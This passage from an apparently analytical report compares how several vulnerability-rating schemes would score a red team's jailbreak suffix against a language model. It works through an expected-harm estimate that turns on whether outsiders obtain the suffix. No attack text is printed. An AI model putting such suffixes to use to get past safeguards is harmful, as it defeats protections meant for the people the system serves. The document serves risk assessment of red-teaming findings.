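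### The ratings compared

| Scheme | Rating of the invented suffix | What would change the rating |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS base score | 0 in the chatbot, probably 7.0 to 8.9 in the invoice processor | Damage the model can do to data or services |
| EPSS | No score, and presumably a very low one in a similar system for triggers | Publication or signs of use |
| CISA's priorities | Below the most urgent class | Known attacks |
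| Wang and colleagues | Low priority in the chatbot | A way for outsiders to find it with few queries |
| Automated scanner | Between 0.1 and 27 percentage points of the success rate | Number of attempts that use it |
| Clymer and colleagues | Up to $75 million a year | Time an outsider needs to obtain or replace it |

The largest practical disagreement is over the suffix. Wang and colleagues would give it low priority, while Clymer and colleagues' calculation could make it the main source of risk. They differ because they treat the red team's access to the weights differently. The safety case requires a red team with at least the attackers' resources and permits more, because extra resources make the estimate more cautious. The three days are therefore a realistic estimate of the time an attacker would need only if outsiders can do what the red team did.

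Suppose instead that there is a 1% chance that outsiders will have the suffix throughout the coming year. The expected harm is then 0.01 × $75 million + 0.99 × $5 million, or $5.7 million. At a 50% chance, it is $40 million. The developer can measure how well the suffix works to within a few percentage points, but most of the difference between these estimates comes from the chance that outsiders will have it, which the red team's experiment didn't measure.
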